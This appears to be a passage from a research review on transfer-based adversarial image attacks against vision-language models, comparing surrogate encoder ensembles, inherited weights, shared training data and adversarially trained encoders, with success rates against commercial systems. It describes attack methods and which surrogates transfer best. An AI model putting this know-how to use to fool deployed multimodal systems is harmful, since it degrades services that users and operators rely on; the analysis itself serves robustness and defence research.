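The larger mixed set has six encoders and the CLIP set has four, so the gain may come partly from the number of encoders. The comparison lacks a control set of six CLIP encoders. Such a set could also have done better than the CLIP set, because going from four CLIP-based encoders to six raised average success by about five points in the 2026 attack on open models, even though success was already near its maximum.

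The set with three CLIPs is the closest in size to the all-CLIP set, with only one more encoder. It scored 14 points higher on Astra, 5 higher on Luna and 1 higher on Sol. The two mixed sets differ only by one CLIP B/32, but their scores on Sol are 13 points apart. Either that encoder matters a great deal against Sol and not at all against Astra, or rates from 100 images are too unstable to show such differences.

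### How large the sampling error is

For a success rate p measured on n independent images, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

A rate of 60% on 100 images has a standard error of 4.9 points. If the two tests are independent, the difference between 60% and 73% has a standard error of about 6.6 points, so the gain on Astra is about two standard errors. The gain on Sol is slightly more than two standard errors, and the gain on Luna is only a little more than one.

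These tests used the same image pairs, which could make the comparison more precise. If 13 images changed from failure to success on Astra and none changed the other way, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If 30 changed from failure to success and 17 from success to failure, the evidence would be about as weak as the simple calculation suggests. The published rates are compatible with both cases. Agreement among the three GPT-6 models is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate experiments would be, because all three models were tested on the same perturbed images.

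The paper's other experiments repeat the four-CLIP attack with apparently the same settings, and the rates differ considerably:

| Experiment | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 60 | 61 | 76 |
| Test of step sizes | 69 | 69 | 72 |
| Test of budgets | 68 | 64 | 58 |

The mixed set's 73% on Astra is only 4 or 5 points higher than the results of the other two runs. The 18-point range on Luna is more than twice the gain there. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a range that large, so something else probably varied between runs, such as the perturbed images or the commercial model behind the interface.

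Zhao and colleagues also tested the four-CLIP attack on 1,000 pairs, where the standard error is about 1.6 points. It succeeded on 53% of images against Astra, 52% against Sol and 61% against Luna, all lower than in the main comparison. They did not run the mixed sets on these pairs. Doing so would have settled whether a gain of 13 points is real.

### Evidence from larger samples

Two other papers allow a rough comparison with 1,000 pairs. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) ran older attacks with their original settings, so M-Attack used three CLIP encoders and M-Attack-V2 used four. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin et al., 2026) ran the same attacks with MPCAttack's five encoders. Both papers used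 a threshold of 0.5 and drew their images from the same collections.

Four targets clearly appear in both: GPT-5.4, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3-78B. These are the average success rates on them, in percent.

| Attack | Original surrogates | Wang and colleagues, original surrogates | Jia, Qin and colleagues, mixed five |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | Three CLIPs | 43.0 | 45.0 |
| M-Attack-V2 | Four CLIPs | 61.4 | 60.7 |
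| MPCAttack | Mixed five | 66.7 | 64.3 |

MPCAttack used the same encoders in both papers, so its 2.4-point drop roughly indicates the effect of the papers' other differences. After correcting for that drop, the mixed set seems to have added about 4 points to M-Attack and 2 points to M-Attack-V2. The correction is crude because the papers used slightly different prompts and possibly different image pairs, either of which could affect some attacks more than others. Even so, a 13-point benefit from mixing would probably still show in this comparison. GPT-6 models were not among the targets, and the added encoders could have a larger effect on them.

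The two groups also disagree about MPCAttack's loss. With the same five surrogates, Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack-V2 beat MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points on the GPT-6 models. Jia, Qin and colleagues found almost no difference between the two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (45.4% and 45.3%) or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (72.3% and 72.4%), but MPCAttack did better on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 67.3% compared with 52.5%. Its joint loss therefore does not reliably improve transfer from a mixed set of encoders.

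The attack method mattered much more than the mixture of encoders in these experiments. With the same five encoders, average success on six commercial systems was 34.8% for M-Attack and 75.0% for IAU-FOA, the method of Jia, Qin and colleagues. IAU-FOA matches groups of similar patches as well as whole-image vectors, and varies the picture's brightness and colour balance at each step. Without those variations, its success fell from 85.5% to 67.5% in a test on 100 pairs.

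Changing the weights of the five encoders mattered less. IAU-FOA gives more weight to an encoder whose similarity to the target image has just risen. If one encoder's similarity rises by 10% and the others stay the same, its weight is about 1.08 and theirs are about 0.98. The average success rate was 85.5% with this rule, 80.0% with equal weights and 81.7% with random weights. Random weights did slightly better than equal ones, so gaps of a few points probably mean little in this test, which also used 100 pairs.

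Wang and colleagues used the same mixed set without relying only on final layers. Their attack picks intermediate layers whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the whole ensemble's gradient. This favours features the surrogates have in common, which the attacker hopes the target shares. In a test on 100 pairs, removing this step cut success on GPT-5.4 from 69% to 36%. Combining encoders with different objectives may therefore help more when the attack also uses their intermediate layers, although some of the drop could come simply from using fewer layers.

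### Which of the two added models helped

Zhao and colleagues added InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 at the same time, so their experiment on GPT-6 cannot separate the two encoders' effects. Their four-encoder swaps suggest that DINOv2 contributed little, but they tested those swaps on older systems. If InternVL3-1B produced most of the gain, the result is weaker evidence about mixing objectives than it first appears.

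The training history of InternVL3-1B's encoder overlaps with CLIP's. According to *Intern-S1* (2025), the larger InternViT-6B began with contrastive training and later learned to predict words. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) describes how developers trained this 300M encoder to imitate InternViT-6B's vectors and then continued with word prediction. InternVL3-1B's residuals may therefore be correlated with those of the CLIP surrogates.

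It also differs from them in ways unrelated to its objective. Zhu and colleagues describe input tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, each of which the system reduces to 256 vectors by merging every four patches into one. That implies 1,024 patches per tile, 32 along each side, with each patch 14 pixels wide. If an attack enlarges a 224-pixel image to fit, each patch covers a width of only 7 original pixels, half what a CLIP encoder with 14-pixel patches covers at 224 pixels. This finer grid could make the gradients more varied even if the two encoders were trained with the same loss.

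Li, Xu and colleagues found that replacing InternVL3-1B with InternVL3-2B improved MPCAttack. Both models start from the same vision encoder, so the improvement must come from their later training or from the larger model's captions, which are also used in the loss. Either could improve the attack without a new training objective for the encoder.

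## Inherited encoders and shared web-scale training data

CLIP encoders have been the usual surrogates for attacks on vision-language systems, and they have mostly worked better than DINOv2. Three explanations are plausible. The target may contain CLIP or an encoder derived from it (inheritance). CLIP and the target's encoder may have learned from many of the same web images (shared data). Or both may have learned to match images with text (similar objectives).

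If inheritance explains the advantage, the advantage depends on sharing particular weights. Perturbations computed on CLIP L/14 should then work best on systems that use CLIP L/14 unchanged, less well on systems whose developers trained those weights further, and no better than perturbations from another surrogate on systems with an unrelated encoder. Pulfer and colleagues found something similar with self-supervised encoders, whose perturbations lost most of their effect once the target's encoder had been fully retrained.

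If shared training data explains the advantage, then for two CLIP encoders trained on different collections, attacks built on each encoder should transfer best to targets trained on that encoder's collection. A DINO encoder trained on CLIP's images should also be a better surrogate for CLIP-based systems than a DINO encoder trained on ImageNet.

If CLIP's advantage as a surrogate comes from having a training objective similar to the target encoder's, the advantage should persist when the two encoders have different weights and training images. A self-supervised surrogate should also beat CLIP on a system built around a self-supervised encoder. If CLIP won there too, it would be a better surrogate in general.

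Shared weights, training data and objectives could all contribute to transfer at once, and most experiments can't separate them. When an attack is computed on CLIP and tested on LLaVA, the source and target models have all three in common. Hu and colleagues' segmentation systems had the same problem.

### Which encoders the target systems contain

Zhang and colleagues tested open systems with a range of encoders. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo use CLIP L/14, and BLIP-2 uses EVA-CLIP. Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL each have their own encoder. Qwen2.5-VL uses a transformer that accepts images at their original resolution, InternVL3 uses InternViT, and Kimi-VL uses MoonViT.

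Encoders that developers build themselves can still be related to CLIP. InternVL3's smaller encoder learned by imitating InternViT-6B, which began with contrastive training. MoonViT reportedly started from SigLIP's weights, and Qwen2.5-VL's encoder reportedly went through a stage of CLIP-style training from scratch. If so, every encoder in the group either learned to match images with captions or imitated one that did. These systems can therefore help test how inheritance affects transfer, but they are of little use for testing the effect of the training objective.

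Most commercial developers do not disclose their encoders, so outsiders cannot check whether successful transfer from CLIP to GPT or Claude depends partly on inherited weights.

### One CLIP surrogate against six systems

Zhang and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations on CLIP L/14 with their Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA), which concentrates the changes on the parts of a picture that its caption mentions. The average perturbation budget was 8. A judging model compared the system's caption for the altered picture with the original picture, and the attack succeeded if the caption no longer fitted.

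The table also shows the average drop in image-caption similarity across five CLIP models, and the systems' error rate when classifying small images into ten classes.

| System | Encoder | Captions judged wrong (%) | Fall in caption similarity | Class errors, no attack (%) | Class errors, attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP L/14 | 99.8 | 0.129 | 54.0 | 99.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP L/14 | 55.4 | 0.018 | 7.2 | 65.2 |
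| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 38.6 | 0.017 | 28.4 | 84.0 |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 41.2 | 0.015 | 17.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Own | 39.0 | 0.012 | 9.6 | 51.0 |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 33.2 | 0.012 | 13.4 | 54.6 |

The two systems that use the surrogate's encoder had the highest rates of wrong captions, as expected if they inherit its vulnerabilities. LLaVA doesn't seem to be unusually easy to attack in general, because perturbations computed on BLIP-2 caused wrong captions at similar rates in LLaVA (28.4%) and Qwen2.5-VL (26.8%).

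But the gap between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo is 44 points, three times the gap between LLaVA and InternVL3. OpenFlamingo is fragile in general. It misnamed more than half of the unaltered pictures, and perturbations computed on BLIP-2 spoiled 59.4% of its captions. The encoders may also differ slightly. LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP L/14 that OpenAI trained further on images 336 pixels wide. If the surrogate was the original 224-pixel version, each of LLaVA's patches covered an area only about 9 pixels wide in the surrogate's image.

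Outside these two systems, having a related encoder has a smaller effect. The attack raised class errors by 58 points on LLaVA, 56 on BLIP-2, 50 on InternVL3 and 41 on both Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL. The systems rank in the same order by fall in caption similarity, but not by judged captions, where BLIP-2 did slightly better than InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL. On the first two measures, the damage to Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL was roughly two thirds of the damage to LLaVA. If the systems are about equally vulnerable, most of CLIP's effect doesn't require the target to contain CLIP's weights.

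Zhang and colleagues also asked questions about text in pictures, but those results are weak evidence about transfer. Kimi-VL's error rate rose from 8% to more than 50% under every attack, including the weakest. The errors probably have a cause common to all the attacks, such as shrinking the picture to the surrogate's input size, which would make small print illegible.

On commercial systems, the attack using CLIP L/14 alone spoiled only 16.6% of GPT-4o's captions and 12.4% of Gemini 2.0's. The judge might have rejected some of those captions even without the attack. Using three CLIP encoders and randomly changing the input at each step raised the rates to 80.0% and 66.8%. The low single-encoder rates are not evidence that either system contains CLIP L/14 unchanged, but they don't rule it out, because resizing or compression before the encoder could also have weakened the perturbation.

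### Changing the surrogate with LLaVA as the target

Zhang and colleagues then kept LLaVA as the target and changed the surrogate, which avoids comparing systems that are not equally vulnerable to attack. The image-only method in the table is the untargeted attack first used on Bard.

| Surrogate | Wrong captions, GDA (%) | Wrong captions, image-only attack (%) | Fall in caption similarity, GDA |
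|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 55.4 | 38.4 | 0.0180 |
| CLIP B/16 | 36.6 | 21.0 | 0.0047 |
| SigLIP | 34.2 | 24.6 | 0.0035 |
| DINOv2-base | 19.6 | 16.4 | −0.0010 |

CLIP L/14 and CLIP B/16 share a training objective and training data, but switching from L/14 to B/16 lowers attack success by 17 to 19 points and reduces the drop in similarity to about a quarter of its size. Inheritance is the obvious reason, although B/16 is also smaller and has a different patch size.

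SigLIP does about as well as CLIP B/16, though it was trained on different web images with a slightly different loss, so the choice of web dataset seems to matter little here.

DINOv2 is the weakest surrogate even though its patch size matches LLaVA's. LLaVA's captions of images attacked using DINOv2 fitted the pictures no worse than captions of unaltered images did. The judge's 16% to 20% rejection rate for DINOv2 may therefore be close to its rate for ordinary captions. GDA relies on a text encoder, which DINOv2 lacks, so the image-only attack is the fairer comparison. With that attack, CLIP B/16 leads DINOv2 by only about 5 points and SigLIP leads it by 8. These leads could come from the training objective, but they could also come from CLIP's and SigLIP's broader web data.

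*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* includes a small test that varies the target's encoder. Attack success was highest on CLIP L/14, followed by EVA-CLIP-8B, SigLIP and InternViT-6B. This order is expected if inheritance aids transfer, because EVA-CLIP's developers started from a network trained to reproduce the features of an earlier CLIP model.

The paper calls this test preliminary and does not describe its set-up. The 82% success rate on CLIP L/14 equals the paper's rate with full access to its main target, so the drop to 52% on EVA-CLIP may simply be the difference between full access and transfer. If the test used the paper's usual 200 scenarios, the 7-point gap between EVA-CLIP and SigLIP could easily be due to chance. EVA-CLIP-8B and InternViT-6B are also many times larger than the other two encoders, and Pulfer and colleagues found larger encoders harder to attack.

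### What the encoders learned from

The training collections differ in size, in source and in how much outsiders know about them. The figures below come from Liu and colleagues, the model names that Zhao and colleagues list, and *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025). "Examples seen" counts an image every time it is used in training, including repeats.

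| Encoder | Training images | Captions | Examples seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million web images, undisclosed | Yes | 12.8 billion |
| LAION-trained CLIP B/16 and B/32 | About 2 billion web images, openly listed | Yes | 34 billion |
| SigLIP | WebLI, Google's own web collection | Yes | 40 to 45 billion |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images, chosen to resemble ImageNet and similar sets | No | 1.9 billion |
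| DINO | 1.28 million ImageNet images | No | 0.4 billion |

OpenAI, LAION and Google all collected captioned images from the public web, so their datasets probably overlap. Nobody outside OpenAI can count how many images its dataset shares with LAION's. Comparing attack transfer between encoders trained on these two datasets with transfer between encoders trained on the same dataset therefore probably compares partly shared data with fully shared data.

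The training data for CLIP and DINOv2 differ more. DINOv2's collection contains no captions, and its developers selected images resembling those in standard research datasets. It has far fewer signs, labels, charts and screenshots than web collections do, and a system for reading documents and screenshots needs an encoder that handles such images.

### OpenAI's encoders against LAION's

Zhao and colleagues compared ten encoders, including OpenAI and LAION versions of both CLIP B/16 and B/32, which allows one test of shared data. Each row below compares the similarity scores of two surrogates of the same size and patch size on one target.

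| Target | Surrogates | OpenAI-trained surrogate | LAION-trained surrogate | LAION's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16, LAION | B/32 | 0.53 | 0.61 | +0.08 |
| B/32, LAION | B/16 | 0.27 | 0.34 | +0.07 |
| B/16, OpenAI | B/32 | 0.55 | 0.53 | −0.02 |
| B/32, OpenAI | B/16 | 0.37 | 0.39 | +0.02 |

On LAION-trained targets the LAION-trained surrogate wins clearly, and on OpenAI-trained targets the two are about equal. Shared data alone would have given OpenAI's surrogates a matching lead on OpenAI's targets. One way to account for the pattern is to suppose that LAION's encoders are better surrogates everywhere by some amount b, and that matching data adds a bonus m:

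b + m ≈ 0.075 on LAION's targets

b − m ≈ 0 on OpenAI's targets

Both b and m are then just under 0.04. The DINOv2 encoders can be used to check b, because they were trained on neither collection and their scores should reflect b alone. On these encoders, the LAION-trained surrogates lead by 0.04 on average.

The patch-14 targets show the same pattern. OpenAI's surrogates lead by 0.01 and 0.06 on OpenAI's L/14, and LAION's lead by 0.06 and 0.08 on the large LAION encoder.

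Sharing training data seems to improve transfer, but the gain is small compared with the 0.10 to 0.17 lead that CLIP surrogates have over DINOv2 surrogates on CLIP targets. The images alone may not explain the gain, because the LAION encoders also share a training recipe, including training length, which could make their gradients more alike. Leads on different targets are also only roughly comparable.

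### Transfer without shared images

*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) ran a more extreme test on classifiers. It divided ImageNet's classes into two groups and trained the surrogate on one and the targets on the other, so the surrogate shared no classes or training images with the targets.

The attacker perturbed images towards a class that the surrogate knew and counted a success when the target chose a particular one of its own classes. With perturbations aimed at "train", six target networks classified images as "large vehicle" 44.8% of the time on average. Aiming at "beetle" produced "spider" 27.8% of the time, but aiming at "boat" produced "large vehicle" only 6.3% of the time. These rates come from the stronger of two attacks, and the weaker one never averaged more than 8.1%.

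Adversarial transfer therefore does not require shared training images, at least between classifiers. But all the images came from ImageNet, so both sets had the same general style, and the networks had the same training objective. Transfer would be harder from a surrogate trained on X-rays to a target trained on holiday photographs.

### The same images with different objectives

Two studies trained CLIP and self-supervised encoders on the same images. Neither tested how well perturbations transfer, but both help determine whether CLIP and DINO represent images differently because of their objectives or their training data.

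Liu and colleagues worked at a small scale, with 10 million web images and the ViT-B/16 architecture. CLIP and DINO were almost equally good at recognizing ImageNet classes (65.8% and 66.4%), but CLIP was far better at telling car models apart (74.7% compared with 54.1%).

Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of images that one encoder considered similar and the other didn't. CLIP grouped pictures by the objects and written words in them, even when the style changed, while DINO responded more to colour and style. DINO's usual training shifts colours at random, which should have made it less sensitive to them, so the prediction drawn from its loss was wrong about colour. The results are still consistent with the broader prediction that an image can approach its target in DINO's space by taking on properties that a description would leave out.

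In LLaVA, the CLIP and DINO encoders scored within half a point of each other on general questions, reasoning and documents, but on reading text in pictures the CLIP version scored 47.5% and the DINO version 40.0%. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's lowered the overall average only from 41.4% to 40.8%, which is consistent with the similar results of CLIP B/16 and SigLIP as surrogates against LLaVA.

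Fan and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, training encoders of one to seven billion parameters on 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of CLIP's training data. They trained one set with CLIP's objective, another with DINOv2's (Web-DINO) and a third with MAE's (Web-MAE). They then froze each encoder and fed its image features to the same language model, which answered questions from 16 benchmarks.

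At two billion parameters, CLIP averaged 53.0 and Web-DINO averaged 50.8. Most of the difference came from text and chart tasks, where CLIP scored 36.1 and Web-DINO scored 26.8. Web-DINO had the higher average from five billion parameters upwards.

Changing the training images also had a large effect. When Fan and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter Web-DINO only on the 1.3% of images that contained charts, tables or documents, its score on text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, above CLIP's. Versions trained on ImageNet did worse on every measure and did not improve with size. Replacing DINOv2's images with web images also made the encoder's vectors align better with a language model's vectors for the matching captions, although neither version was trained on text.

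DINOv2's weakness as a surrogate may therefore come partly from its training images. If so, adversarial examples made on Web-DINO should transfer better to systems that answer in words than those made on DINOv2. Nobody seems to have tried Web-DINO as a surrogate.

Other evidence points to the training objective. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared how different encoders arrange the same images in embedding space. Encoders with image-text training arranged them most similarly, whatever their data or architecture, as expected if similar objectives produce similar embeddings. However, encoders with similar embeddings can have different gradients, and an attack depends on the gradients.

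### The experiment that would settle the question

The decisive experiment would use encoders that all share the same architecture and patch size. One would serve as the encoder of the target vision-language system, and the attacker would run the same attack from four surrogates.

| Surrogate | Random starting weights | Images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own encoder | Same | Same | Same |
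| A second training run | Different | Same | Same |
| An encoder trained on other images | Different | Different | Same |
| An encoder trained with another loss | Different | Same | Different |

The other surrogates are each compared with the second. If the four success rates were, hypothetically, 90%, 60%, 50% and 30%, using the target's own weights would add 30 percentage points, sharing its images 10 and sharing its loss 30. Published experiments include no equivalent of the second surrogate, so they cannot separate the effect of inherited weights from the effects of everything else that two copies of CLIP have in common.

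The experiment also needs one target built on a CLIP encoder and one built on a DINO encoder. If the surrogate with the matching objective worked best on each target, similarity between objectives would be the explanation. If the CLIP surrogate worked best on both, CLIP's objective would make it a better surrogate in general.

For the images, two collections with no overlap would give the largest contrast, and intermediate amounts of overlap would show how quickly the effect fades. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) provides a suitable design for classifiers. It trains the surrogate and the target on separate datasets with varying overlap and measures how much the attack changes the target's accuracy on held-out images.

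Much of what is needed already exists, because Liu and colleagues have published their code and built LLaVA systems around their matched CLIP and DINO encoders. They trained the encoders on four GPUs over three days, so a university group could afford to repeat the runs with different starting weights.

Even this design can't fully isolate the effect of the loss. CLIP needs captions, which give it information that DINO never receives, and DINO normally needs altered views of each image. Comparing captioning and contrastive encoders isolates the loss better, because both can learn from the same images and captions, as Tschannen and colleagues' encoders did.

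The other difficulty is scale, since CLIP outperformed Web-DINO at two billion parameters but did worse at five billion. A difference in transfer between small encoders trained on 10 million images might therefore shrink or reverse in encoders as large as those in current systems.

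## Adversarially trained encoders as surrogates and as targets

Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to perturbations by training it on perturbed images. Developers use it as a defence, but it also makes it unusually easy to isolate the effect of the training objective on transfer. Researchers have fine-tuned several copies of one CLIP encoder, each with a different adversarial loss, and measured transfer between them. The resulting encoders have the same architecture, patch size and starting weights, so they differ mainly in the fine-tuning loss.

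### Training on the worst version of each image

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbed version of each image that raises it most:

L_adv = Σᵢ max L( φ(zᵢ), yᵢ ), with no pixel value of zᵢ more than ε from xᵢ

Here φ is the encoder, xᵢ the original image, yᵢ its label and zᵢ the perturbed image. Each training step runs a short attack on the current encoder to find an approximate zᵢ, then adjusts the encoder's weights by gradient descent to lower the loss on zᵢ.

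TeCoA applies adversarial training to CLIP by matching perturbed ImageNet pictures with the names of their classes. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) see two problems with it. The loss covers only a fixed list of classes, so the vectors for everything else may drift. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths, so those may drift too. This matters for systems like LLaVA, which use the vectors without normalizing them.

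Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor text:

L_FARE = Σᵢ max ‖ φ(zᵢ) − φ₀(xᵢ) ‖², with the same limit on zᵢ

where φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, whose weights stay fixed. Finding zᵢ amounts to an ordinary untargeted attack on the embedding, and training then pulls the embedding back. The unperturbed image is itself one of the permitted versions, so a low loss also keeps the vectors of clean images near CLIP's. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into a finished LLaVA without retraining the rest.

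Schlarmann and colleagues prove that when an image's vector moves, its cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most twice the distance moved, divided by the vector's length. For example, if a vector of length 10 moves by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1. FARE's training takes two passes through ImageNet, which uses about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

*Sim-CLIP* (2024) replaces FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity, on the grounds that a vector's direction captures the meaning of an image better than its length. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) finds that images perturbed to lower their cosine similarity with a text description may no longer fool CLIP when similarity is measured with richer descriptions, and that training on such images gives a less robust encoder.

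### Transfer between versions of one CLIP encoder

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put four versions of CLIP L/14 into LLaVA-1.5 and kept the connector and language model the same. They computed untargeted attacks through the whole system with a budget of 4. The table gives the percentage of questions that each target got wrong, out of 500 that all four systems answered correctly without an attack.

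| Surrogate's encoder | Target: CLIP | Target: FARE | Target: TeCoA | Target: Sim-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 2.2 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 2.4 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

Perturbations from ordinary CLIP had almost no effect on the three robust encoders, although all three were initialized from CLIP's weights. Shared initial weights are therefore not enough for perturbations to transfer, and a short period of training with a different loss can eliminate the transfer.

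Attacks transferred better between robust encoders with more similar losses. FARE and Sim-CLIP are both trained to keep their vectors close to CLIP's, and attacks made on either one worked nearly as well against the other as attacks made on the target's own encoder. Attacks made on TeCoA, which is trained to classify images, were about half as effective against either of them. With 500 questions, a gap of more than 5 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

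This is some of the best evidence that the training objective itself affects transfer to a vision-language system. But LLaVA's connector was trained on CLIP's vectors, which TeCoA preserves less well, so the connector may account for part of the gap. The encoders' training recipes may also differ in more than the loss.

Schlarmann and colleagues had already found that attacks from ordinary CLIP fail on robust encoders. They also found that an attack could transfer between systems with different language models if both used ordinary CLIP. Images perturbed on OpenFlamingo with ordinary CLIP reduced LLaVA's caption score from about 115 to 25.5 when LLaVA used the same encoder. When LLaVA used the robust encoder FARE instead, it scored 108.8 on those images, no lower than its normal score with that encoder.

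### Larger robust encoders in the June 2026 study

FARE must stay close to CLIP, which may limit how robust it can become. AdvXL avoids that limit by applying adversarial training on a much larger scale. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes AdvXL's two training stages. The encoder first learns to match perturbed web images with their captions, using CLIP's frozen text encoder. It then learns to classify perturbed ImageNet images. AdvXL's vectors differ from CLIP's, so Malik and colleagues had to train a connector and fine-tune the language model to work with them.

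The tests covered AdvXL in two sizes, H and the larger G, along with CLIP and a FARE encoder trained at a budget of 4. The next table shows results for untargeted attacks at a budget of 8. Each cell gives the CIDEr score for captioning, then the percentage score for question answering. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Surrogate's encoder | Target: CLIP | Target: FARE | Target: AdvXL-H | Target: AdvXL-G |
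|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 / 75.7 | 117.3 / 66.6 | 108.4 / 66.4 | 110.4 / 68.0 |
| CLIP | 2.0 / 32.8 | 114.1 / 66.3 | 108.4 / 65.8 | 109.8 / 67.7 |
| FARE | 44.9 / 44.5 | 19.1 / 22.6 | 105.3 / 65.7 | 104.6 / 66.5 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 / 73.5 | 96.6 / 62.6 | 44.1 / 30.4 | 95.1 / 62.4 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 / 70.9 | 100.2 / 63.4 | 93.1 / 60.6 | 46.6 / 35.3 |

With an ordinary surrogate and a robust target, transfer again nearly vanished. Perturbations made with CLIP lowered the robust systems' caption scores by at most 3%.

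In the other direction, robustness alone did not make an encoder a strong surrogate for CLIP. FARE's perturbations removed 65% of the CLIP system's caption score, but AdvXL's removed only 10% to 12%. FARE started from CLIP's weights and was trained to reproduce its vectors, whereas AdvXL's only known link to CLIP is the text encoder.

Transfer between robust encoders was modest. Perturbations made on either AdvXL encoder removed about 14% of the other's caption score and 15% to 18% of FARE's. Perturbations made on FARE removed only 3% to 5% of the AdvXL encoders' scores.

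Malik and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer well within the CLIP family and within the AdvXL family but poorly between them. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports the same pattern. The table supports this only in part, because CLIP's attacks failed on FARE, its own descendant, and AdvXL's attacks damaged FARE's captions slightly more than they damaged the other AdvXL's. (On questions, the AdvXL encoders did hurt each other more.)

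Attacks made using FARE transferred to CLIP better in the June study than in the experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues. At a budget of 4, they lowered the CLIP system's question-answering score by 16 points in the June study but fooled it only 2.2% of the time in the other experiment. The June attack was stronger because it tried several correct answers as labels and was repeated on images where it had failed. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also counted only questions that all four systems could answer, which were probably easier.

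Malik and colleagues also ran an attack computed on five ordinary encoders at once: three CLIP transformers, a ConvNeXt-L and SigLIP. The budget was 16, and GPT-4 judged whether each system's description correctly identified the main object in 100 pictures. The best systems used AdvXLCLIP, a version of AdvXL without the ImageNet stage, and were 10 to 12 points more accurate than the closest other robust systems. The standard error of such a difference can be as high as 7 points, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The ensemble contained no robust surrogate, so this test provides little evidence about an attacker who expects a robust target.

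### Why the perturbations look like image content

Suppose an encoder can recognise a dog from its outline, where pixels differ from the background by 50, or from a faint texture that changes pixels by 2. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4 can erase or reverse the texture, but can weaken the outline by only 8%. Adversarial training therefore penalises reliance on the texture much more heavily than reliance on the outline. Once the encoder stops using the texture, the attacker has to alter the outline, and the perturbation starts to follow the image's visible content.

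Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured this by marking each pixel value as +1, −1 or 0, according to whether its gradient was positive, negative or close to zero. Ordinary CLIP's marks were scattered like noise, and its map had almost no similarity to the robust encoders' maps, which resembled one another and were concentrated on meaningful parts of the picture.

They use this to explain why attacks transfer better from robust encoders to ordinary ones than the other way round. An attack on an ordinary encoder spreads its changes over many pixels that a robust target barely responds to, while an attack on a robust encoder changes parts of the picture that an ordinary target also uses. But changing a picture's content can also fool networks that share no particular weakness, especially at large perturbation budgets, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues prefer tests with a budget of 4 to the usual 16.

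### Slightly robust surrogates

Work on classifiers suggested that slightly robust models make better surrogates. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that attacks transferred best when the surrogate had been trained against very small perturbations. The gain was slight for untargeted attacks but large for targeted ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that the benefit extends to transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, and to attacks that match an image's internal representation instead of its class. Most attacks on vision-language systems match representations in this way.

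*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) attributes the peak to two opposing effects. Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, so its gradient changes less as the attack moves the image, but it also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of ordinary targets. With a small training budget, the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) confirms that, for targeted attacks, slightly robust classifiers are much better surrogates than ordinary ones.

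The question is still open for vision-language systems. The FARE encoder in the June study is much more than slightly robust. *Everywhere Attack* used surrogates trained against perturbations with an overall length of 0.01. If pixel values there run from 0 to 1, a budget of 4 per pixel value allows a length of about 6 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The two studies of transfer in LLaVA each include only one ordinary encoder, so neither compares a robust surrogate with an ordinary one on the same ordinary target. FARE's 65% may be better or worse than CLIP B/16 would achieve against CLIP L/14. A useful experiment would train FARE at several budgets well below 2 and run a targeted attack from each version on systems with unrelated encoders.

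### What a developer gains and gives up

Malik and colleagues also attacked each system with full access to its weights, at a budget of 8. Caption scores are averaged over two datasets and question scores over four. The last column gives scores on one of those four, which tests reading text in pictures.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, no attack | Captions, attack | Questions, no attack | Questions, attack | Reading text, no attack |
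|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 | 42.9 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 | 31.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 |
| ViT-B/16, robust ImageNet classifier | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 | 22.6 |
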